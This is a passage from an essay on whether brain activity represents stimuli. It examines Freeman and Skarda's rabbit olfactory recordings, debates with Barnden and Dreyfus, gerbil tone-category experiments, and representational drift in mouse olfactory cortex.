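4. Attractors and basins are enough to explain what the bulb and the animal do.
5. Therefore animals do not represent the odors they respond to.

The recordings support step 1, although the maps changed much less between stages of training than from day to day. But step 1 only rules out a fixed copy, and a pattern can have content without being a fixed copy. It might represent what the odor means for the animal, and then it should change when that meaning changes. Skarda and Freeman supplied some evidence for this themselves. Corner and Noest had suggested that the new patterns might concern the rabbit's response rather than the odor, and Skarda and Freeman answered that the patterns were equally closely related to both. Each of the four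 rabbits that learned the task had nine distinguishable patterns, and the same odor could have different patterns when it required different responses. But the maps seem to have changed even for odors whose consequences stayed the same, so any such meaning would have to depend on the whole task.

The mathematician René Thom asked in another commentary whether an odor would produce the same map if it predicted a shock instead of water. If the map stayed the same, it could not represent which outcome the odor predicted, though it might still represent the odor's importance.

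Content could also lie in the relations among patterns. Suppose two electrodes record strengths of (2, 1) for odor A, (5, 1) for odor B and (2, 5) for odor C. Plotted as points, A is 3 from B and 4 from C, and B is 5 from C. If learning a fourth odor adds 3 to every first number and 2 to every second, all three patterns change but the distances do not. The patterns would still show that A is more like B than like C. If content lies in these relations, a change in every pattern would not show that the content had changed. However, relations alone do not determine which odor each pattern stands for, so something would still have to connect the patterns to the world.

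Freeman's experiment could not test this possibility. No two odors appeared together in more than one stage of training, so nobody could check whether the relation between them persisted when the rule changed.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which builds storage and comparison into the definition of a representation. Freeman and Skarda were arguing against the idea that an animal holds a "search image" of an expected odor and checks each sniff against it. The burst comes after the odor, which is a fair objection to that idea. But a representation of a present odor does not have to exist before the odor arrives, just as a fuel gauge can represent the fuel level even though it moves only after the level changes.

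Freeman and Skarda also considered whether the strengthened connections might be the stored representations. They objected that the brain would then have to search the whole collection before it could classify an odor as new, and that animals react too quickly for this. The objection assumes that the brain checks the items one at a time, but in their own model the odor excites the right assembly directly, without a search. The connections are still a form of storage because they last from one sniff to the next, were strengthened by past encounters with a particular odor, and determine how the bulb classifies the next sniff. Ronald Rosenfeld, David Touretzky and their colleagues, who worked on early artificial neural networks, read the same findings as support for "distributed representations", in which content belongs to a pattern across many elements.

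Step 4 faces a different problem, which is that an account of the bulb's dynamics might predict every burst without explaining why the rabbit's behavior succeeds. Skarda and Freeman began with the premise that when a rabbit responds correctly, odor-specific information must exist somewhere in the bulb "to serve as the basis" for the response. On this premise, the rabbit's success depends on a relation between its neural activity and the odor, which is close to what Shea requires of a representation. The premise therefore leaves something for content to explain, though it does not establish that the amplitude pattern is the relevant activity.

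Freeman and Skarda's remaining argument was that the meanings researchers assign to brain activity exist in the researcher's brain, not the animal's. Brette later made a similar point about neural codes. This argument is a good reason not to infer content from a successful classifier, but it is weaker against theories that derive content from learning and from the activity's effects on the rest of the animal's brain.

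### Could the patterns be symbols?

Barnden (1987), in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, asked what prevents anyone from regarding the patterns as symbols. Skarda and Freeman themselves had described a learned odor as pushing the bulb into a distinctive, stereotyped state. Barnden suggested that if the state varies with context, the rest of the brain could extract a symbol from the part of the pattern that stays the same. Barnden also thought that evidence from an early stage of smell processing could do little to undermine theories about thinking, because people who believe in mental symbols did not generally expect to find them so early.

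Barnden also objected that describing the bulb only in terms of interacting cells doesn't show that it lacks symbols. A computer scientist can describe a running program entirely in terms of electrical interactions, even though the program manipulates symbols. Robert Brown made a similar point in another commentary, observing that someone can look at a printed page and find only patterns of grey.

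Skarda and Freeman replied that their claim was about how the brain is organized to process information, not whether symbols are visible in the tissue. They allowed that someone could still call the patterns symbols, but saw no benefit in it. Symbols are useful in theories of thought because they keep their identity when a system combines them and draws inferences from them, and nobody had a model of how to do logic with symbols that change with their context. Skarda and Freeman said this argument applied to early perception too, because the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a prominent defender of mental symbols, had described early perception as working by something like inference.

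This is a reasonable answer about symbols, but it does not settle whether the patterns have content. Nobody can combine a fuel gauge's readings into an inference either, but the readings still have content because they can be wrong about how much fuel is left.

The change between stages was small, so there could be a constant part, as Barnden suggested. But this part might be only the outline that made each rabbit's map recognizable with any odor or none. Applying an old classifier, unaltered, after a change in the rule would help settle this.

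Another commentator, Donald Perkel, asked how the rest of the brain could identify an odor from such a changeable pattern. Skarda and Freeman proposed that the bulb's synchronized output triggers a change of state in the olfactory cortex, which begins the selection of a response, but they admitted they did not know how this happens. According to Freeman's 1991 account, each cell in the cortex adds up signals from thousands of bulb cells, and the cortex then forms a burst with a different map. The cortex therefore doesn't receive the bulb's map as researchers plot it. Its response could still depend on the pattern, because different cortical cells may add up signals from different sets of bulb cells, but recordings from the bulb alone cannot show that it does.

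Gerhard Werner, a psychiatrist, agreed with Skarda and Freeman more than any other commentator did. Werner thought that talk of representations had become superfluous, yet described the bulb's states as meaningful because they are regularly related to events in the world and indicate possible actions. Werner called them the neuronal system's own symbols. Skarda and Freeman rejected that phrase, but many philosophers would call a state with both properties a representation. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a representation. The recordings give good reason to doubt that the bulb contains fixed, context-free symbols, but much less reason to doubt that its states have any content.

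### Dreyfus's rabbit and the carrot

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Freeman's model in a dispute about artificial intelligence. He had long criticized programs that work from explicit descriptions of the world. Such a program may contain thousands of facts, and it has to work out which are relevant whenever the situation changes, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people doing something skilled respond directly to what the situation calls for. He read them as saying that people do this without representing the situation at all. Freeman's model seemed to show how a brain could work this way.

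In Dreyfus's version, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, such as a carrot. Success strengthens the active connections, and a new attractor forms. The next time the rabbit smells a carrot, its brain enters this attractor and the rabbit is ready to eat. The attractor results from all the rabbit's past experience with carrots, and it responds to this carrot as something to eat. On Dreyfus's account, it does not represent the carrot, its smell or what to do with it. Since each new attractor also shifts the others, the rabbit's whole sense of what matters stays up to date, and the rabbit never has to search a list of facts for the relevant ones.

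The recordings show that learning affects the bulb's maps, but not that each new odor changes the rabbit's whole perceptual world. The small shift in the other maps may have made no difference to the rabbit.

The story also doesn't clearly avoid representation. On Millikan's approach, a state that occurs in response to food and prepares the animal to eat has a content, roughly *food here*. If the rabbit bites into carrot-scented plastic, that content is false. Dreyfus even supposed that the brain moves to another attractor when an action goes less well than anticipated, and an anticipation can be wrong. Michael Wheeler, another philosopher influenced by Heidegger, accepted "action-oriented representations", whose content concerns what the animal can do rather than neutral facts. Dreyfus rejected these too, but the carrot example gives little reason to do so.

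Dreyfus did accept that people use representations when they stop to solve a problem, and Freeman and Skarda accepted that humans have a capacity for representation. Cases in which an animal pursues something that is not there are harder for both views to explain. Freeman and Skarda compared purposeful behavior to the growth of an embryo, which becomes a newborn without containing any image of one. They suggested that a hungry animal might likewise pass through a series of attractors that ends in eating, without representing the meal in advance. The comparison shows that reaching an end does not always require a representation of it. But an embryo cannot make the kind of mistake a rabbit makes when it looks for food in a place from which someone has removed it.

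### What chaos adds

A chaotic process follows exact rules but looks random, and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a very different result. One example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten steps, a start of 0.300 gives about 0.04, while a start of 0.301 gives about 0.62.

Skarda and Freeman had two main reasons for thinking that the bulb's background activity is chaotic rather than random. They estimated that four to seven independent quantities would be enough to describe a rabbit's resting EEG, far fewer than random noise would need. They also reproduced the activity with deterministic equations. Alan Garfinkel, whose commentary was otherwise favorable, warned that such estimates have pitfalls and recommended further checks.

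In the model, chaos keeps the bulb from falling into an old pattern when the animal smells a new odor, so the bulb can form a new one. Stephen Grossberg objected that chaos is not necessary for this. He and Gail Carpenter had proved that an artificial network without chaos could learn new categories while keeping its old ones. Skarda and Freeman answered that the network differed too much from the olfactory system to serve as a counterexample. But they conceded that they had no proof that chaos is essential to recognizing patterns, and that a steady state with some random noise might work equally well.

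*Mind, Brain, and Chaos*, a philosophical work that draws on Freeman, makes the much stronger claim that chaos theory is the only current approach to the brain that can close the gap between explaining brain states and explaining mental states. The rabbit evidence gives this claim little support, at least where content is concerned. The researchers identified odors from the amplitude pattern, not from the irregular waveform that all the electrodes shared. Replacing the chaotic background with random noise would not change the evidence about what the maps encode, as long as the maps and their effects stayed the same. Besides, recognizing an odor requires the bulb to ignore small differences between sniffs, while chaos magnifies them.

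In the model, basins let the bulb ignore these differences by grouping many receptor patterns under one response, so they bear more directly on content. So far these patterns all come from a single odor, which is hardly a concept, but the grouping could go wrong. Barnden asked whether two familiar odors presented together might push the bulb into the pattern for a third. If the rabbit then behaved as though the third odor were present, that would be some reason to call the pattern an error. Skarda and Freeman replied that odors are unsuitable for this experiment because mixing them can create new ones, as when butter and vanilla smell like cake. They recommended testing their theory in vision or hearing first.

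## Gerbils that learn to sort rising and falling tones

Freeman's group later tested other senses. In *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Prepyriform, Visual, Auditory, and Somatesthetic Surface EEGs* (1996), Barrie, Freeman and Lenhart placed grids of 64 electrodes over the areas of rabbit cortex that handle sight, hearing or touch. The rabbits learned to tell a CS+ from a CS− in the matching sense. As in the bulb, all the electrodes in a grid picked up the same waveform at different strengths. In *Analysis of Spatial Patterns of Phase in Neocortical Gamma EEGs in Rabbit*, which describes similar recordings, a single shared component accounted for more than 90% of the variance on average.

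Activity in these areas does not follow the rhythm of breathing, so the researchers could not use sniffs to predict when a pattern should appear. Instead, they moved a short window along each recording in steps of 20 milliseconds. They tried window lengths from 10 to 500 milliseconds and chose 120, which separated the two stimuli best. At each step they treated the amplitude pattern as a point in a space with 64 dimensions, one per electrode, where similar patterns form clusters. They then tested whether the points for 20 CS+ trials lay apart from those for 20 CS− trials. The two sets of points lay apart in brief episodes of 50 to 200 milliseconds, with gaps of 100 to 200 milliseconds between episodes.

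When the researchers reversed which stimulus was rewarded, the patterns changed, so the failure to track a stimulus is not unique to smell. Barrie and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the patterns depend on context and learning. Fixed decoders, like those in the imagined mouse experiment, would show whether the patterns followed the reward or were replaced by unrelated ones.

### Tones the gerbils had never heard

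Two stimuli per task are also too few to reveal a concept, even if the patterns they evoke never change. In 2001 Frank Ohl and Henning Scheich, of the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg, published an experiment with Freeman in which gerbils had to learn a category. The stimuli were tones that glide in pitch. They can differ in length, steepness and frequency range, but each one either rises or falls. A glide from 1 to 2 kilohertz and a glide from 2 to 4 kilohertz both rise, though they share almost no frequencies. A glide from 4 to 2 kilohertz covers the same frequencies as the second but falls, so it belongs to the other category.

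The experiment used Mongolian gerbils in a box with two compartments separated by a low hurdle. A gerbil had to cross the hurdle when it heard a rising tone, or it received a mild shock to the feet. When it heard a falling tone, it had to stay where it was.

*Neurobiologie des Kategorienlernens und der Konzeptbildung* (Ohl, 2014), a lecture on this work, presents the results for four gerbils over six blocks of training, each with a new pair of tones. Performance in the first session of a block is the most informative measure, because a gerbil that has learned to sort by direction should do well immediately, while one that learns tones one at a time has to start again with each new pair. The gerbils began by learning tones one at a time, then switched abruptly to sorting by direction, each at its own point in training, and the change lasted.

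The gerbils' transfer to new tones is better evidence that they learned a category than the abruptness of their improvement. In *State Transitions During Discrimination Learning in the Gerbil Auditory Cortex*, Kozma, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained seven gerbils on a single rising tone and a single falling one, and also found a sudden change in behavior. The gerbils first learned to escape the shock by crossing the hurdle, and later to avoid it by crossing in time. One gerbil's rate of correct crossings rose markedly in the third daily session, while its rate of wrong crossings stayed at about 10%. So gerbils can improve suddenly without learning a category. Ohl nevertheless calls the switch in the 2001 experiment an "aha" experience. In *Functional Reorganization via Phase Transitions in Early Sensory Areas During Category Learning*, Kozma, Sokolov and colleagues treat that interpretation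 as a goal for research.

Psychologists use stricter criteria than a sudden improvement. Sturdy, who studies how animals categorize sounds, lists several: an animal must tell members of a category apart, it must find members of different categories easier to tell apart than members of the same one, and its sorting must carry over to new examples. The gerbils clearly met the last criterion. Their category was also simple. *Categorical Auditory Working Memory in Crows* points out that the gerbils applied one fixed distinction from long-term memory and never had to switch between categories or hold one in mind.

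### Distances between patterns

While the gerbils learned, Ohl and colleagues recorded from 18 electrodes over a 3 by 1.2 millimeter area of auditory cortex. They calculated from moment to moment how much the patterns differed, and used the peaks to pick out episodes that might matter. Some peaks came immediately after the tone began, and others came later, at varying times. Once a gerbil had begun to sort by direction, the distances between the late patterns matched its categories, so patterns for different rising tones were closer to one another than to those for falling tones. Ohl's lecture gives a p-value for each gerbil, all below 0.019.

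Grouping by category across tone pairs is a stronger result than successful decoding, because a decoder trained on each pair can succeed even if the patterns don't group this way. Suppose two electrodes record strengths of (6, 2) for the rising tone in one pair and (2, 6) for the falling tone. If a second pair gives (7, 2) for rising and (2, 7) for falling, the patterns group by category, since each new pattern is 1 away from the earlier pattern in its own category and 6.4 away from the one in the other category. If the second pair instead gives (2, 7) for rising and (7, 2) for falling, a decoder trained on that pair would do just as well, because its two patterns are equally far apart in both cases. But a decoder trained on the first pair would get both new tones wrong.

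The researchers looked for episodes when the patterns for rising and falling tones differed, which produces large distances within each pair. That selection does not explain why the pattern for the rising tone in one pair resembles the pattern for the rising tone in the next.

Freeman could not test the relations among patterns with his bulb recordings. In the gerbils, these relations came to reflect a grouping the animal had learned, rather than the physical similarity of the sounds. Researchers who look for clusters in language models' activations rely on the same kind of relations.

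### Sorting sixty trials

In 2003 Ohl's group, again with Freeman, published a closer analysis of the early and late patterns. Four gerbils took 5 to 12 days to learn to tell one rising tone from one falling tone. Both tones were 250 milliseconds long and between 2 and 4 kilohertz. The researchers analyzed a session of 60 trials, 30 with each tone, from after performance had leveled off. Each trial's recording lasted six seconds and began two seconds before the tone.

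They kept the 120-millisecond window and 20-millisecond steps that Barrie and colleagues had used for rabbits, so at least they did not tune the window to the new data. Within each window, the strength of the signal at the 18 electrodes gave a list of 18 numbers. The classification then went as follows:

1. Divide the 30 rising trials into two halves of 15, and do the same with the falling trials.
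2. Average the patterns in each half, which gives two averages for rising tones and two for falling tones.
3. Compare each pattern from the first halves with the two averages from the second halves. If a rising trial lies closer to the rising average, count it as correct, and likewise for falling trials.
4. Repeat the comparison in the other direction, using the averages from the first halves to classify the second.

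No trial helped to form the averages used to classify it, and each window received a score between 0 and 60. Guessing would give 30 on average. The probability of guessing at least *n* trials correctly is

P(*X* ≥ *n*) = Σ C(60, *x*) / 2⁶⁰, summed from *x* = *n* to 60,

where C(60, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* trials out of 60. The researchers counted a window as significant if this probability was below 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.0032. In practice a window needed at least 41 correct trials, or 68%, for which the probability is 0.0031.

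That standard is strict for a single window, but the four seconds after the tone began contain (4,000 − 120)/20 + 1 = 195 windows. If the tones made no difference to the cortex, an average of about 0.6 windows (195 × 0.0031) would still pass in each gerbil. If the windows were also independent, the chance that at least one passed in a given gerbil would be about 45%.

The windows are not independent, because neighboring ones share 100 of their 120 milliseconds. The overlap leaves the average at 0.6 false results per gerbil but makes false results come in runs, so fewer gerbils would have at least one. Only 33 windows fit into four seconds without overlapping, and with those alone a gerbil's chance of at least one false result would be about 10%. The true chance is probably between 10% and 45%. Because of the overlap, a peak that stays significant over several windows is not much better evidence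 than a single significant window.

The researchers did not correct for the number of windows. They relied mainly on the strict threshold to limit false positives, and they also ran the analysis on the two seconds before the tone, when any significant result must be false. But for each gerbil they took the first peak as the early pattern and the largest later peak as the late one, and choosing the largest peak favors peaks inflated by chance. The probabilities may also be slightly too low, because the calculation treats the 60 classifications as independent even though the trials in each half determine the averages used to classify the other half.

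Still, all four gerbils had a late peak. If each had a 45% chance of showing a false peak, the chance that all four would show one is about 4%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. The late patterns are therefore probably real, although the one selected for a particular gerbil may contain a lot of noise. The evidence for the early patterns is stronger because they always came directly after the tone began.

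### The tone map and beyond

To find out where the information was, the researchers left out electrodes at random and repeated the classification, usually 40 times for each number left out. With 15 of the 18 electrodes, the typical score was as good as with all of them. For the late patterns, the typical score fell steeply around 12 electrodes and was no better than guessing with 11 or fewer. The researchers concluded that the late patterns extend over at least two thirds of the recorded area.

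The researchers also looked for the electrodes whose removal did the most damage. In the early patterns, these always formed a connected patch over the part of the auditory cortex's tone map (its orderly layout of sound frequencies) that responds to the frequencies in the tones. In the late patterns, they were scattered over the grid and differed from one gerbil to another. When the researchers compared the spacing of the electrodes with 10,000 random arrangements, the early patterns were significantly more compact with two, four, eleven or twelve electrodes removed.

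The early result is convincing, since noise is unlikely to single out the correct part of the tone map in four animals. The late result is harder to interpret. If the late peak were false, no part of the cortex would matter more than any other, so the electrodes singled out would also be scattered. A score chosen for being the highest will also tend to drop when some of the data are removed, which could make the late patterns seem to need more electrodes than they do. The rabbit recordings give the researchers' interpretation some independent support. Barrie and colleagues found that no electrode contributed more than the others, although 16 of the 64 were enough.

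Together, the two gerbil studies suggest that a sound first evokes activity in its place on the tone map, then patterns over a wider area. How similar these later patterns are to each other seems to depend on what the animal has learned. Only the 2001 experiment connects them with a category, because the gerbils in 2003 had just one tone of each kind to classify.

### "Rising" or "cross the hurdle"

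Of the patterns in these animal recordings, the late ones in gerbils are the most likely to carry a concept. The gerbils learned a grouping that covers sounds they had never heard, and their cortical patterns came to reflect it, whereas Freeman's rabbits learned only individual odors. The gerbil patterns therefore pass the first of the five tests for encoding and much of the second, which is whether a pattern extends to new instances.

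The second test also covers whether the pattern extends to mere correlates of the concept, and the evidence on this has a serious gap. In the 2003 study, a rising tone always meant that the gerbil should cross the hurdle, and the 2001 study did not separate rising tones from crossing either. *Categorical Auditory Working Memory in Crows* also describes rising tones as the signal to change compartments in the gerbils' category task. A late pattern that accompanies every rising tone might therefore reflect the direction of the tone, the threat of a shock or the preparation to cross.

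Transfer to new tones does not help to decide among these explanations. A gerbil that has learned the category will prepare to cross whenever it hears an unfamiliar rising tone. If the late pattern reflects that preparation, it will appear for every new rising tone and no new falling one, so the patterns will form two clear clusters. Their timing makes this explanation more plausible, because late patterns can come well after the tone begins, when a gerbil may be getting ready to move or already moving.

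Only the gerbils' mistakes break the link between the tone and the response:

| | Gerbil crosses | Gerbil stays |
|---|---|---|
| Rising tone | correct | mistake |
| Falling tone | mistake | correct |

Trained gerbils make few mistakes. The gerbil that Kozma and colleagues describe in most detail crossed wrongly on about 10% of 48 falling-tone trials, or roughly five times a session. Even with more of these errors, the result would be hard to interpret. The late pattern for rising tones might appear when a gerbil crossed at a falling tone because the gerbil had misjudged the tone, in which case the pattern would be wrong in the way the fifth test requires, or because the pattern accompanies crossing.

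The blocks before a gerbil's sudden switch could provide better evidence. A gerbil that learns one pair at a time still ends up crossing at the rising tone and staying at the falling one, as it will later do with every pair. If its late patterns do not group by category even when it is already responding correctly, then crossing alone cannot be what groups them later. The argument works only if the earlier patterns come from sessions in which the gerbil was already responding correctly, and if its crossings were about as quick and confident as later ones. It fails if those patterns come from a block's first session, because the gerbil's responses then changed at the same time as its patterns.

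Results from rabbits give reason for caution. Barrie and colleagues used nearly the same method on the same kind of cortex, and the rabbits' patterns changed when they reversed the contingency. If the gerbils' late patterns also changed after a reversal, they would not be patterns for "rising".

Studies of other animals confirm that auditory cortex can carry signals about actions. The Hearing Health Foundation's *Surprising Role of Auditory Neurons in Learning Revealed by Study in Mice* describes 2024 research in which the activity of certain auditory cortex neurons followed what the mice did more closely than what they heard. When the researchers temporarily silenced these neurons, the mice had trouble learning the task. So activity related to an action may be useful to the animal without standing for a category of sounds.

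Ferrets provide some evidence for the other interpretation. Yin, Strait and colleagues (2020) trained ferrets to sort sounds into categories and found neurons in the auditory cortex that still responded by category when the animals only listened. Preparation for a movement cannot easily explain that, but a learned expectation might, since an animal may still associate a sound with its usual consequence outside the task. *Category learning drives cortical attentional gain to diagnostic dimensions of perceptual information*, a brain-imaging study of people, also reports lasting changes in auditory cortex after category learning. Both results make it more plausible that auditory cortex holds information about a learned category and not only about the response, but neither settles what the gerbils' late patterns encode.

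Once a gerbil sorts new tones well, the experimenter could test what its neural patterns follow by making falling tones the signal to cross. After the gerbil learns the new rule, the experimenter could use the old averages, unchanged, to classify late patterns for tones the gerbil has not heard before. Rising tones should still fall into the old rising cluster if the patterns follow direction, but into the old falling cluster if they follow the response or the threat of shock.

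### Removing the auditory cortex

To claim that the late patterns encode something, one must also show that the rest of the brain uses them. The nearest thing to an intervention in gerbils is a brain-damage study, *Bilateral ablation of auditory cortex in Mongolian gerbil affects discrimination*. Ohl, Wetzel and colleagues (1999) removed the auditory cortex on both sides and tested the animals in the same kind of box. The gerbils distinguished steady tones of different pitch as well as before, but they were worse at telling rising tones from falling ones.

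The impairment depended on when the surgery took place. Gerbils that lost the auditory cortex before training crossed less often than healthy animals at the tone that signaled a shock, but made no more wrong crossings. Gerbils that lost it after training crossed as often as before at that tone, but more often at the other tone. The cortex might therefore play different roles in learning the discrimination and remembering it. The researchers noted that both results would also fit a purely sensory problem, in which the gerbils no longer hear the glide properly.

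*Right auditory cortex lesion in Mongolian gerbils impairs discrimination* (1998) found that damage to the right auditory cortex alone made the task much harder to learn, while damage to the left made no difference. The 2003 recordings came from the right side, so the electrodes were at least over tissue that matters for the task. *The role of neuronal populations in auditory cortex for category learning* (2008) concludes more broadly that animals can generally manage simple conditioning without the auditory cortex, but that it plays a part in learning categories.

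None of this shows that the gerbil uses the late patterns. Surgery removes the early patterns too, and all the single-cell activity that the electrodes could not resolve. The early patterns already distinguish rising from falling tones, and they come soon enough to guide the response. A gerbil might depend entirely on the early patterns, while the late ones arise as a by-product of the decision. Losing the cortex would then impair it just as much. The lesion study also measured discrimination between rising and falling tones, a different ability from sorting unfamiliar ones.

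Brain damage can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a role that the damaged area normally plays. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* (O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr, 2019) reports that destroying the auditory cortex did not affect mice's performance on steady tones, even four hours later, but that briefly suppressing the same area with light made them do somewhat worse. Other pathways may take over quickly once the cortex is gone, or sudden suppression may disturb areas that normally work with the cortex. The gerbils' good performance on steady tones after surgery therefore does not prove that an intact gerbil does not use its auditory cortex for them.

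To test the late patterns themselves, an experimenter would have to interfere only with activity after the early response. The experimenter could suppress the cortex starting a few hundred milliseconds after the tone begins, provided the gerbil had not already begun to cross. Changing a late pattern from the rising cluster to the falling one, and seeing whether the gerbil stays put, would be more informative but much harder, because late patterns come at unpredictable times and each electrode picks up the combined voltage of many cells.

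## Mice whose odor responses drift while their behavior does not

The rabbit and gerbil recordings could not show whether the same cells kept responding to the same stimulus from week to week. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues studied this for smell in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), following individual neurons in mice for 32 days. They recorded from the piriform cortex, the main part of the olfactory cortex, which receives signals directly from the olfactory bulb. Many neuroscientists had thought that the set of neurons active there determines which odor an animal perceives. If so, an odor should activate much the same neurons for as long as the animal can recognize it.

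Neural responses to the odors changed steadily, even though the odors stayed the same and the mice kept avoiding one they had learned to fear. Neuroscientists call this kind of gradual change representational drift.

### The same neurons for 32 days

Following a neuron for a month is difficult because a slight movement of the electrode can replace one cell's spikes with a neighbor's. The researchers cemented a thin probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull, gave the tissue at least five weeks to settle and then recorded every day. In six mice, they followed 379 neurons for the full 32 days, about two thirds as many as they found on the first day. Every eighth day, each mouse smelled four or eight odors, seven times each. The mice had no task, and no odor was paired with an outcome.

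Over the month, neurons gained or lost responses to particular odors. The researchers calculated R², the share of the variation in one set of responses that another set predicts. It was 0.94 between two halves of the same day's trials, but 0.08 between days that were 32 days apart. Only 2.8% of neurons responded stably to the whole set of odors. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (Morales, Muñoz and Tu, 2024) gives this figure as 2.5%, and gives 6.6% for any single odor.

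Unlike the rabbit and gerbil experiments, the study also tested whether a decoder trained on one day's patterns worked, unchanged, on later days. The decoder's accuracy fell as the interval grew and was close to chance after 32 days. The researchers repeated the test in one mouse using only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, because earlier work suggested that this early activity is enough to identify an odor. With four odors, chance was 0.25, and the decoder's accuracy fell from 0.74 on the first day to 0.33 on the last.

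A decoder trained afresh each day worked nearly as well at the end of the month as at the beginning, and the share of neurons that responded to an odor hardly changed. On any single day, the patterns discriminated between the odors, so they passed the first test for encoding. But they failed the third test because the link between a pattern and its odor broke over the month.

A small group of neurons might still have had stable responses that identified the odors while the rest changed. To test this, the researchers trained a decoder on data from four test days, which should have led it to give more weight to neurons whose responses stayed the same. On day 32 its accuracy was 26%, slightly lower than the 30% of a decoder trained on day 24 alone. The experiment gave no evidence of a stable group, at least among the neurons the probe could record.

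### The angle between two patterns

To measure the speed of drift, the researchers treated each pattern as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron and calculated the angle between arrows from different days. Suppose three neurons respond to an odor with 5, 2 and 2 spikes on day 0 and with 4, 4 and 1 spikes on day 16. The average is 3 on both days. Subtracting it leaves (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2), and the angle θ between these is given by

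cos θ = [2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−2)] / (√6 × √6) = 3/6 = 0.5,

so θ is 60°. The value 0.5 is also the correlation between the two patterns. An angle of 0° means that the patterns have the same shape, and 90° means that they are uncorrelated. Doubling every count on day 16 would leave the angle at 60°, so the measure reflects how activity is distributed among the neurons and ignores its overall strength.

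Part of the 60° is noise, because responses vary from trial to trial even within a day. The researchers estimated this part by measuring the angle between the average pattern from odd-numbered trials and the average from even-numbered trials on the same day. If that angle were 44° in the example, the drift rate would be (60° − 44°)/(16 days) = 1° per day.

The patterns in the mice drifted by an average of 1.3° per day. A curve fitted to the angles rose toward 89.4°, covering about 63% of the remaining distance every 28.3 days. At that angle, two patterns for the same odor have almost nothing in common.

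### An odor that predicted a shock

These odors meant nothing to the mice, which may be why the neural responses to them drifted. In another experiment, five mice smelled one odor eight times with a foot shock and a second odor eight times without one, all in a single session. The researchers tested them the next day and again 16 days later. Each mouse's head was fixed, but its body rested in a tube that it could pull up around itself, much as it would retreat into a burrow. On both days the mice retreated from the shock odor but not from the others.

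The patterns still drifted, by an average of 1.2° per day for the shock odor, 0.9° for the odor without a shock and 1.0° for neutral odors. The differences were not statistically significant. With only five mice, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the shock odor runs from 0.7° to 1.8°. A modest stabilizing effect is therefore possible, but there was no sign of a large one.

The researchers tested avoidance only up to day 16, when the patterns still partly resembled the originals, which limits the contrast between drifting responses and stable behavior. In the mice that smelled neutral odors, R² was still 0.31 at that interval. Retreating from one odor among six is a coarse decision, and what remained of the original pattern may have been enough for it. Testing avoidance after two or three months, when the fitted curve predicts almost no resemblance, would show whether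 the behavior can persist after the original pattern is gone.

If it can, theories that derive content from learning, such as Dretske's, face a difficulty, because learning could not have connected behavior to a pattern that first appeared weeks after the shocks. A defender could say that learning gave the function to the whole pathway from nose to behavior, or to whatever process produces each new pattern. In either case, the unit that carries the content would not be a fixed pattern of activity.

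### Daily exposure

Repeated experience made the patterns more stable. Two groups of five mice smelled the same four odors every day for 16 days. The first group then continued to smell them daily, while the second smelled them only every eighth day. Both groups also began to smell four new odors every eighth day.

| | Familiar odors | New odors |
|---|---|---|
| Daily exposure continued | 0.4° per day | 0.9° per day |
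| Daily exposure stopped | 1.0° per day | 1.0° per day |

Daily exposure to an odor more than halved the drift rate, but only while the exposure continued. After sixteen days of exposure ended, the patterns were no more stable than those for odors the mice had never smelled before.

Testing an animal every day also exposes it to the stimulus every day, and this exposure may produce the stability that the experimenter reports. A pattern that lasts through a month of daily sessions might disappear after a month without them.

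### Why the rabbits' maps seemed steadier

Freeman's maps stayed much the same within a stage of training and changed when the rule changed, whereas the mice's patterns changed without a new rule. The experiments differed in what the researchers measured, which brain area they studied and what the animals were doing, and any of these differences might explain the contrast.

The measure could matter because combining the signals of many cells can hide changes among them. Suppose two cells beneath a surface electrode respond to an odor with 6 and 2 spikes one month and with 2 and 6 the next. The pattern across the cells has changed, but the total is still 8. A surface map could therefore stay the same while the responses of the cells beneath it changed. Recording both kinds of signal together for several weeks would test whether this happens. The mouse probe picked up a combined voltage, but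 the researchers used it only to time sniffs in the early-response analysis, and the recording sites covered less than a third of a millimeter, too little for a map like Freeman's.

The brain area might also matter, since the rabbit electrodes were on the olfactory bulb and the bulb's output may be more stable than the cortex's. Shani-Narkiss, Beniaguev and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, imaged mitral cells in mice and found that their odor responses remained stable over months, at least compared with the much larger changes under anesthesia. A decoder identified 52% of odors from a set of 11 when trained and tested on awake mice, 56% when trained and tested on anesthetized mice, and 18% when trained in one state and tested in the other.

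Other recordings suggest that odor responses in the olfactory bulb drift too. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation*, analyzed images of mitral cells in mice that smelled the same odors daily. For pairs of very similar odors, a decoder was right 71% of the time on the day it was trained but 56% six days later, with chance at 50%. Zheng and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Shani-Narkiss's group and found about as much drift when the mice had little or no exposure to the odors between sessions. Both groups' conclusions can hold, because a change can be small next to the effect of anesthesia and still be large enough to reduce a decoder's accuracy. Together, though, these findings make it hard to attribute the rabbits' steadier maps to the bulb alone.

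The simplest explanation may be that the maps stayed stable partly because the animals kept practicing. The rabbits met the same odors in session after session, as did the mice whose responses to familiar odors drifted slowly. However, practice does not explain why the maps changed abruptly between stages, because one odor always carried over from each stage to the next with its consequence unchanged.

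### Possible faults in the recordings

If a probe gradually lost one neuron and picked up another, the change would look like drift, so Schoonover and colleagues checked their tracking in several ways. The shape of a neuron's spikes on day 32 had a median correlation of 0.97 with their shape on day 0, compared with 0.31 for the spikes of different neurons. The typical neuron appeared to move 3.5 micrometers relative to the probe, less than half the distance to the neuron with the most similar spikes. Neurons whose spikes changed shape more were no more likely to change their odor responses.

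The exposure experiment provides stronger evidence that the drift did not come from losing track of neurons. In the group that smelled the familiar odors daily, patterns for familiar and new odors drifted at different rates in the same neurons during the same sessions. Tracking errors should have affected both sets of patterns similarly.

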